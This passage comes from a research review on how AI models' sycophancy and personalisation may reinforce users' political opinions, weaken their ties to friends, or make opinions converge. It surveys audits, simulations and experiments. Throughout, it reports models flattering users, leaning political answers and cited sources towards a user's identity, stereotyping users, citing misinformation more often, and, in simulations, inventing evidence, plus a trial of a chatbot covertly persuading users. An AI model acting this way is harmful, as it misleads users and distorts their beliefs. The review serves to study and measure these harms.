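The main work by Ibrahim and colleagues consists of five other studies, with 3,075 people, on how a model's agreement affects users' relationships with other people. In one of the short studies, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic model expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18) than people who had used a neutral model did. They were also more likely to feel that they had already discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26). This is a plausible first step towards talking to friends and family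 less.

The longest study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and a fourth group did not use AI. The chat history reset after every conversation, so the models had no memory of earlier ones.

Participants in the sycophantic group still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to AI, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). Over the three weeks, they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt no less understood by them.

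This is the best evidence so far that an assistant's behaviour can alter the place of other people in someone's life. However, the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery matters most there. Everyday conversations would probably produce smaller effects. The researchers also planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They tracked advice-seeking and satisfaction weekly, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. The two main results therefore show that a sycophantic assistant differs from a neutral one, but not that either is worse than having no assistant.

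People may choose the sycophantic model anyway. When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, but they more often said it understood them best.

### From personalisation to sycophancy to harm

Audits provide evidence that memory makes some models more agreeable, and experiments by Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams support the claim that agreeable assistants make people surer of themselves and less warm towards their friends. Together, these findings do not establish that personalisation has these effects on people, because it is not known whether personalisation in real products raises sycophancy enough to produce them.

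The size of the increase matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the sycophantic model in the real-conflict experiment always took the user's side, that the critical one never did, and that the effect is proportional to how often a model does so. Meta's researchers found that a user profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while the largest increase that Jain's team found with a memory profile was 45 points. The expected changes in people's belief that they were in the right would be:

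0.07 × 1.04 ≈ 0.07 points

0.45 × 1.04 ≈ 0.47 points

On a seven-point scale, the smaller change would be hard to detect in a trial of ordinary size, and the larger would be a serious concern. Neither is an estimate for a current product, because one audit used invented users and the other used models from 2025.

The DeepMind trial can't settle the matter, because Akbulut and colleagues do not report how sycophantic their three models were. Personalisation may not have made the models agree with participants more, or it may have increased agreement without affecting participants much. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the further possibility that an assistant with a detailed memory could make people feel understood without flattering them, and so compete with their friends as a flattering assistant would. In the DeepMind trial, participants felt no closer to the memory model than to the control,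 which counts against a rapid effect, though five days is a short time for such an effect to develop.

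## Checking whether answers lean towards a user's politics

Personalisation can harden a person's political opinions only if the assistant's answers lean towards those opinions and then influence the person. Researchers can audit the answers to check whether they lean this way.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both ask an assistant whether fraud is likely to decide the next election. If the answers differ, the users' politics may be the reason, but so may the wording of their questions, the news the search tool found, or the random variation in any model's output. An audit therefore needs to keep the wording and search results the same, and repeat the question enough times to average out the randomness.

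Researchers can then score an answer's stance (how far left or right it falls), how confidently it states facts, and which sources it cites. These can vary separately. For example, an assistant might tell both users that there is no evidence of widespread fraud, but tell one flatly and the other after a paragraph calling concerns about fraud understandable, and give them links to different newspapers.

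An assistant can also treat users differently by taking a position with some and not with others. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked about one of five topics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took each user's side, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, though it did not move towards their views. xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. An audit that excluded refusals would have missed this difference in how Claude treated users.

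Five of the six systems held the same position on climate change and Nazism with every user. All six agreed with users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the systems that hold back from tailoring their answers on abortion are able to do so. These patterns can change with a new release. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion but Grok 4.3 did not.

### An unidentified user is not a neutral baseline

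Many audits compare each answer with the one a model gives when it has no information about the user. This helps separate tailoring to the user from the model's own political lean. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. A Democrat who gets a left-leaning answer from GPT-5.5 may therefore be getting the same answer as everyone else.

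Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a further problem. They gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, and varied only how the person asking described themselves:

| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
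| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Compared with the first row, the models' answers shifted far more for Republicans than for Democrats. But when the researchers asked which answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a self-described progressive. The models may already have been answering as if the user were liberal, which left little room to move further left. Comparing the Democrat's answers directly with the Republican's avoids this problem.

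The prompt may have exaggerated the shift because it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could treat as an instruction to answer in that role.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Two analyses from March 2026 appeared to reach opposite conclusions. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok converged on the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. Hvylya reports that John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* found that chatbots drew committed partisans towards the centre, even when the chatbots had information about the person's leanings. Burn-Murdoch's result fits Williams's prediction that language models will pull opinion back towards expert views.

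Bisbee and colleagues had one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, argue with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. DeepSeek played five Americans, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. It never stated the character's ideology, but it was instructed to persuade the chatbot, and it ended the conversation with a codeword when it judged that it had succeeded. The researchers counted each codeword as agreement by the chatbot.

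This measure probably overstates how far the chatbots leaned, because the simulated user both argued the case and judged the result. Many of its positions were also mild enough that a chatbot could agree with them whatever the user's politics. For example, the right-wing activist argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure.

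The questions the researchers asked after each conversation are better evidence, because they were the same for every persona. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in roughly 60% to 70% of conversations with the most right-wing persona, and in over 85% of those with centrist and liberal ones. Its other answers were typically hedged rather than false, and mentioned "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. The persona made little or no difference to either chatbot's answers on the main cause of global warming or on whether vaccines do more harm than good.

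Recommendations varied more. Both chatbots suggested news outlets that matched the persona's politics. Grok recommended books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to the anti-establishment progressive. That persona also received 39% of ChatGPT's suggestions for health-food restaurants, about twice what an even split would give.

Burn-Murdoch used 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users, half of whom had a persona based on real Americans' beliefs. According to Hvylya, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged users towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right. The Washington Post found in its test that Grok leaned left more often than not. A chatbot's usual position therefore evidently depends on how it is tested, and perhaps on which release is tested.

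UnHerd (2026) published a critique by the technologist James Rosen-Birch, who reports that Burn-Murdoch calculated the user's final position as a weighted average:

final view = 0.8 × user's first view + 0.2 × chatbot's view

If so, the analysis did not observe anyone changing their mind. Under the formula, a user becomes more moderate whenever the chatbot's reply is less extreme than the user's view. Rosen-Birch adds that the 20% weight comes from a study of models instructed to persuade people, and that this study does not justify applying the weight to ordinary conversations.

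The two analyses therefore differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Academic audit | *Financial Times* analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Five political types, told to win an argument | Half with a persona based on survey answers, half without |
| Main outcome | Whether the simulated user thought the chatbot had come round | Where the user would end up if they moved a fifth of the way to the reply |
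| Comparison | Chatbot's answers to other personas | The user's own starting point |

### How both can be right

The different comparisons explain most of the conflict. Suppose that opinions on immigration run from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, and that a chatbot's usual answer sits at −2. A conservative at +8 asks about immigration, and the chatbot, which has information about his politics, gives an answer at +3. The answer has moved 5 points towards him, which is pandering. It is also 5 points more moderate than he is, so Burn-Murdoch's formula moves him towards the centre:

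0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7

With the chatbot's usual answer, he would have moved further:

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6

In this example, tailoring halves the moderating effect but does not reverse it. Comparing 7 with 8 tests whether chatbots make partisans more extreme, and here the chatbot made the man less extreme. Judging personalisation requires comparing 7 with 6, the score he would have if the chatbot had no information about him. On that comparison, personalisation has left him more extreme.

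The formula also leaves out how certain people are of their positions. A man who hears a chatbot concede half his argument might stay at +8 but become more certain, which a weighted average of positions can't represent.

### What one remembered line does to an agent's sources

The simulated users in *AI Pandering* argued their case in the same session, so the results do not show what a stored memory would do. Hagar (2026) tested the effect of stored memory in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, using TRACE, a program that lets researchers change one component of an AI agent at a time. An agent is a model that can use tools, in this case a search engine.

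Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre and three from the right, and the tenth promoted a false or unsupported claim. Only the memory varied. It was a line or two of text placed just before the question, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", with no instruction about how to use it. Hagar ran 3,000 trials and scored the first three sources that each answer cited:

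balance = (right-leaning sources − left-leaning sources) / sources counted

| Memory | Outcome | Change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +33 points |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +33 points |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +39 points |
| Republican | Balance | +0.125 |
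| Democrat | Balance | −0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance | +0.123 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points |

The publisher memories had by far the largest effect, but that effect is the easiest to defend, because a person who likes a newspaper may be glad to see it cited.

The effect of party identity was modest. Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one changes the balance of three sources by two thirds, so the Republican memory had the effect of:

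0.125 / 0.667 ≈ 0.19 replacements per answer

That is about one replacement in every five answers. The memory affected GPT-6.1 Sol most, raising its balance by 0.24, from −0.36 to about −0.12. Its sources moved towards the Republican but still leaned left, much as in the immigration example. The models' usual leftward lean may also explain why the Democrat memory had so little effect.

The memory about distrust had a more troubling effect in one model. It described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misinformation article in 54% of answers, up from 24%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such increase, and the three OpenAI models never cited these articles. The count includes answers that cited an article in order to criticise it, so it measures how often users would be exposed to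 the articles, not how often the model endorsed them. Either the user's distrust or their interest in election integrity could have caused the increase.

As a check, Hagar included a memory that the user kept a houseplant. It made no difference on average, which suggests that the other effects came from what the memories contained. But it moved Claude Opus 5.5's sources 0.133 to the right, further than the Republican memory did (0.073), so the results for any one model are noisy. Memories that the user was a college professor or an estate agent had no significant effect, although each of these occupations leans strongly to one party in the United States. There was no sign that the models inferred a user's politics from an occupation and chose sources to match.

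Hagar used an open-source agent, while commercial assistants have different instructions and much longer memories. A note about party allegiance may stand out more on its own than among thirty others about recipes and deadlines.

### An identity label and a stated opinion

A memory might record a user's political identity, such as being conservative, or an opinion, such as that environmental rules are too strict. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can be sensitive to one and resistant to the other.

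They asked 13 models to comment on short invented news items, based on 450 policy dilemmas in areas such as welfare and energy. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Others contained a first-person opinion with no clue to the writer's identity, and the rest contained both or neither. Three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). For each kind of information, the researchers calculated:

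susceptibility = average shift with right-wing information − average shift with left-wing information

| Model | Susceptibility to identity | Susceptibility to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative score means Kimi K2.5 leaned away from the opinion it was given. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, so the models that shifted most in response to a user's identity tended to shift least in response to a user's opinions. Thirteen is a small number for ranking models precisely. Still, a test that used only stated opinions would make Kimi K2.5 look resistant to political sycophancy, even though its answers can shift a long way when a profile describes the user as a conservative.

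When a prompt included both the user's political identity and an opinion, the shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate effects, not their sum. When the two conflicted, answers sometimes shifted towards the identity. If a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, answers from Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by nearly 7 points. These models were stereotyping the user, adapting to what such people usually think instead of what this person had just written. That could push users away from their own views as well as towards them.

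Leaning may also be harder to notice when it comes from the user's identity rather than from a stated opinion. The judges flagged 9% of ordinary comments for leaving out one side's facts, compared with 28% when the user stated an opinion and 20% when the model had only the user's identity.

These shifts are much larger than most assistants' memories are likely to produce. Each "label" was a description of a group's background and politics, and the prompt told the model that it was writing for someone from that group. In a check of 100 comments, the judges' scores also agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.63).

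### From invented users to real accounts

Invented users have clear and consistent politics, and researchers give the model exactly the information relevant to the question. Real people have vaguer politics, and many hold views from both sides. Bisbee and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper limit.

Researchers looked for pandering in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older ChatGPT models. They scored the political vocabulary in 7,674 conversations from −1 to +1, counting a term such as "undocumented worker" as liberal and "illegal immigrant" as conservative. When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. ChatGPT's political vocabulary therefore partly followed the user's, but a chatbot can repeat a user's term without agreeing with the user.

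The same collection shows that a model may have little information about a user's politics. Among several hundred thousand conversations, the researchers found 3 users who called themselves conservative and 39 who called themselves liberal. Many users who returned seemed to change political sides between conversations.

An assistant may not store a user's political views even when the user states them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, opened ChatGPT accounts for an invented Republican and an invented Democrat. They entered statements such as "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion) up to ten times, and ChatGPT stored none of them. It saved the Democrat's view on abortion only after a discussion of eight messages, then saved the next two views at once. It saved nothing for the Republican after eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

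Once the accounts had some political views stored, ChatGPT's answers to eight other questions differed between them. Answers to the Republican account referred more to the economy and local matters, while answers to the Democratic account referred more to democracy and global matters. Custom instructions had a similar effect. With so few accounts and questions, some of the difference could be due to chance. ChatGPT's newer background process may also store political views more readily than the older feature did.

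In the test closest to real use, Jain's team found that two weeks of students' own chat history did not, on average, bring a model's political explanations closer to the students' views. Nobody has published a comparable audit of accounts with years of history, so we do not know how many contain usable political information, or how often a system retrieves it when the user asks about politics. We also do not know how an assistant responds to a user whose history shows mixed views, such as support for lower taxes, legal abortion and stricter borders. A model that relies on group stereotypes might treat that user as a conservative on every subject.

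## Testing whether users' opinions change

Even if an assistant's answers lean towards a user's politics, the user's opinions may not change. Theoretical models show how agreement could harden even a careful reasoner's opinions. Experiments have measured people's opinions before and after they talked to an AI model, though most of the experiments varied something other than personalisation, such as flattery or an instruction to persuade.

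### When agreement looks like evidence

Suppose a man is 60% sure that a new cycle lane has hurt the shops on his street. He tells an assistant, and it agrees. How much surer he should become depends on how likely the assistant was to agree if he was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, expresses this in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

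new odds = old odds × P(agrees if the claim is true) / P(agrees if the claim is false)

The man's starting odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If he thinks the assistant is twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, each agreeing reply doubles his odds. After three replies, they are:

1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, a probability of 12/13 ≈ 92%

Suppose a user is 60% sure that a claim is true, and an assistant agrees with it in three replies. If the assistant would have agreed even if the claim were false, its replies contain no information about the claim, and the user should still be 60% sure. If the assistant agrees with every true claim and with nine in ten false ones, the three replies should make the user only 67% sure.

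He may also count the same evidence more than once. Three replies based on one newspaper report provide about as much evidence as a single reply, so even with an honest assistant he should stop at 75%.

The man can make this mistake without wishful thinking, because he reasons correctly from a mistaken view of how the assistant chooses its replies. Personalisation could make the mistake harder to avoid. A user who suspects flattery can hide his opinion and ask a neutral question, but an assistant that has stored his opinion could still agree with it. Because his question was neutral, he would then have more reason to think the agreement was independent.

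### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a bias in the examples an assistant chooses. In their model, a user is trying to discover a pattern in the world and tells the assistant a hypothesis, h*. An unbiased assistant ignores the hypothesis and draws an example, d, from the world as it is. A sycophantic assistant draws one from the world as it would be if the user were right:

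unbiased: d ~ p(d | true process)

sycophantic: d ~ p(d | h*)

The user assumes that every example is unbiased. If the examples are unbiased, the user gradually comes to believe the hypothesis closest to the truth. But if the assistant is sycophantic, the user comes to believe h*, however little evidence they had for it at the start.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across users stays the same, provided that users state each hypothesis as often as their confidence in it implies:

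average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here d₀ is what the users had seen before the conversation, and d₁ is the assistant's example. If 1,000 people are each 60% sure that the cycle lane hurt the shops, then after a long enough conversation about 600 would be almost certain that it did and about 400 almost certain that it did not, whatever the truth. The average would still be about 60%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change.

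To test the model, the researchers gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone might guess "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed participants another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

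| What the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The random group also had the highest share of missing confidence ratings, at 16%, compared with 2% in the group that saw confirming sequences. In the planned comparison, contradicting people's guesses did not significantly increase how often they found the rule, compared with confirming their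 guesses, but it clearly made them less confident.

These results support the idea that well-chosen examples can raise confidence without bringing people closer to the truth. However, Batista and Griffiths point out that the ordinary chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for verification, so its response may not have been an attempt to please the user. People also have no loyalty to a guess about three numbers, whereas they may have held a political opinion for decades and heard many arguments about it.

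### True facts and warned users

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates two possible remedies for delusional spiraling, in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. One remedy prevents the chatbot from inventing evidence, and the other warns users about flattery.

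The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and its opposite. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In a share π of rounds, the bot is sycophantic and reports whatever would best support her stated opinion, inventing evidence if necessary. In the other rounds, it honestly reports one of the two pieces at random.

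A user who trusts the bot multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for each report on one side. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This takes 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one:

1.5¹² ≈ 130, a probability of just over 99%

They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy:

| Bot | User | How often the user spiralled |
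|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Trusts the bot | Almost never at π = 0, rising to half at π = 1 |
| Reports only true evidence | Trusts the bot | Less often, but still more as π rose |
| May invent evidence | Knows the bot may be sycophantic | Much less often, with a decline once π reached 0.6 |
| Reports only true evidence | Knows the bot may be sycophantic | Less often than trusting users, but more often than when the bot could invent evidence |

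A truthful chatbot can still mislead users by leaving out facts that support the other side. Users who have been warned find this harder to detect than made-up facts, because selecting true facts leaves weaker statistical evidence. Heavy sycophancy is easier to notice, so users learn to discount it.

Someone who gives a chatbot's political views no weight would never spiral in this way, so Chandra and colleagues go too far when they argue that people cannot be expected to resist better than an ideal reasoner. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or experience of her own to consult between rounds. The trusting user is rational only in that she reasons correctly from a false belief about the bot.

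The simulation shows that sycophancy can be enough to produce false certainty, but it doesn't measure how many people this affects. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, a figure that doesn't show how common such cases are among users. In one case, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

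Neither model includes a memory or a profile. In the simulation's terms, personalisation would matter if it raised π, the share of replies that favour the user's opinion.

### Flattery and political certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, that measured opinion reinforcement directly. Participants rated their position on a political issue (gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare) and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation.

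*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told some chatbots to affirm the participant's view and others to question it, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but judged the disagreeable ones highly biased.

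In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only affirmed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. This agrees with both theoretical models, in which the choice of evidence causes the harm. Removing compliments might therefore make an assistant less pleasant without making it less likely to harden opinions. The participants' belief that agreeable chatbots were unbiased also casts doubt on warning users as a remedy. In the simulation, warnings work because users learn to recognise sycophancy.

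These experiments provide good evidence for the last step of opinion reinforcement, at least within a single conversation. The control group did not discuss politics, so part of the effect might have come from spending several minutes thinking about a subject such as gun control. This can't explain all of it, because the disagreeable chatbots weakened opinions on the same subjects. The chatbots that took the user's side did so because researchers told them to. A personalised assistant would have this effect only if information about the user led it to select facts in the same way.

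Users' own questions can affect which information they see. *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early experiment from 2024, found that people made more one-sided queries with conversational search than with ordinary web search, and that a tool that shared their opinion made this worse. The study predates the memory features of current assistants.

### What tailoring adds to persuasion

An assistant with information about a person could also choose the arguments most likely to persuade them. Researchers usually test this by assigning a model a position to argue. These experiments measure whether personal information makes a model more persuasive, not whether an assistant reinforces views its users already hold.

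Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details "astutely".

In the best-known result, people had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating GPT-4 with personal details about them than after debating a human without those details. But this comparison combines the effect of tailoring with everything else that makes GPT-4 persuasive. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7% higher with the details, with a plausible range from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

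Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, and they now say the comparison cannot establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 an advantage.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 76,977 British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. They personalised the models by adding the participant's opinion and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations labelled with personal data, or using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to the models' effect on a 100-point scale of agreement, with a plausible range of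 0.22 to 0.64. The estimated effect without personalisation was 8.5 points, so personalisation made the models about 5% more persuasive.

The two estimates cannot be compared directly, because Salvi's 49% is a change in odds and the British 5% is a share of the persuasive effect. If we assume that opinions in the British experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, tailoring moved them by 0.43 / 25 ≈ 0.017 SD. That would raise the odds of higher agreement by roughly 3%, which is within Salvi's plausible range. Salvi's study had only 150 debates of each type, too few to distinguish a 3% increase from a doubling, so the larger British study provides the better estimate.

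The formats may also have caused a real difference in the results. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so personal details might have helped it choose which argument to use. The British conversations averaged seven turns, which left room for many arguments. Neither team tested this explanation.

In the British experiments, the amount of information in a conversation mattered much more than tailoring. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so one or two more claims would match the whole gain from personal data. But more persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect on opinions remained.

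A result more directly relevant to reinforcement is that participants who had initially disagreed with the model's position shifted by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants, so the others must have shifted by less than 9.4. This could be because someone who already scores 85 out of 100 can move only 15 points further. Such a person could still become more certain, which the agreement scale would not show.

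### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All the experiments described so far directed people to a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion while people used an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began.

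The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

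| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift away from the participant's original view | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Plausible range | Zero to 0.069 SD | 0.305 to 0.412 SD |
| Shift in an imagined vote | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added suggested conversation topics and economic news when they saw how few people the arguments were reaching.

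The stealth effect was smaller only partly because persuasive messages were rare. Among people who received a persuasive message because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A typical stealth conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in an overt one. Timing may also matter, since the researchers measured the overt effect immediately. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, though those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

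The chatbot in the experiment argued against what people already believed, so the experiment does not test opinion reinforcement. Users bring up their own opinions, so an assistant that agrees with them does not need to steer the conversation towards a subject. Users may also be less suspicious of agreement. Participants in the stealth group found their chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it, whereas Rathje's participants considered agreeable chatbots unbiased. Reinforcement could therefore have a larger effect than stealth persuasion did.

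Other considerations suggest a smaller effect. People who already hold a strong view have less room to move, and political conversations are uncommon whichever side the assistant takes. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about 30 such conversations a year:

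10 × 52 × 0.0575 ≈ 30

The average probably hides large differences, as a few people may talk about politics every day.

The experiment also doesn't show what personalisation adds, because participants in every group who already used an AI assistant could bring a summary of their preferences from it. The researchers found no larger effect among those who had a greater number of persuasive conversations, and the weekly surveys showed no clear build-up over time. These findings are evidence against the idea that brief political remarks add up to a large change in opinion, at least when the remarks oppose the user's view.

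### Do partisans move further apart?

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer to ordinary political conversation by asking models to discuss policies without telling them to persuade anyone. It compared the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Such polls often bring opposing parties closer together.

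The experiment included 4,088 Americans, six models and 65 proposals from earlier polls. About half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave. Three quarters of the participants discussed one group of proposals with a model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls.

Unlike the deliberative polls, a single conversation with a model did not reduce partisan polarisation, but it did not measurably increase it either. On a scale from 0 to 10, the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After conversations with the models, the gap was 0.03 points wider, a change indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.71).

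The gap between parties can stay the same while individuals become more extreme. Suppose half of each party rates a proposal 3 and the other half rates it 7, and a conversation moves those ratings to 2 and 8. Both parties still average 5, although everyone's existing view has become stronger.

Hewitt and colleagues found a hint of this in the overall spread of opinion. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on questions about American politics and 0.10 on questions about chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. But the increase was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from asking people the same questions twice. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test it or compare personalised models with ordinary ones.

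### Opinions that become more alike

The opposite worry is that a model's defaults will make its users think alike, and different companies' models may have similar defaults. In DeliberationBench, the six models changed people's opinions in much the same way, and no difference between them remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Participants still rated some models as much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

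*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu, He and colleagues, describes how this could continue from one generation of models to the next. Models learn beliefs from human writing and repeat them to users. The users then write text that reflects those beliefs, and developers train later models on it. This could reduce the diversity of beliefs and make false ones difficult to dislodge. Qiu and colleagues support the hypothesis with simulations and records of ChatGPT conversations, where the diversity of ideas fell after new models appeared. However, a new model may also attract different users or tasks, so the records do not show that anyone's opinions converged.

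To distinguish convergence from fragmentation, researchers need to measure the distance between people as well as the average opinion. Suppose four people start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and a model's usual answer is at 6:

| What happens | New opinions | Average | Distance from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Convergence: each moves a fifth of the way towards the model's answer | 2.8, 4.4, 6, 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
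| Fragmentation: each moves a fifth further from the midpoint of 5 | 1.4, 3.8, 6.2, 8.6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Common shift: each moves up by half a point | 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

The average alone would not show fragmentation and could not distinguish convergence from a common shift. Certainty and the reasons people give also need separate measures. People could move closer together while each becomes harder to persuade, and users who disagree about a tax might still learn to defend their positions with the same few arguments.

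Personalisation could weaken convergence or cause fragmentation by making political answers vary between users. Convergence and fragmentation could also happen at once on different subjects, for example if an assistant gave everyone the same account of how a vaccine works but adapted its discussion of abortion to each user.

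## Designing a study that would separate the explanations

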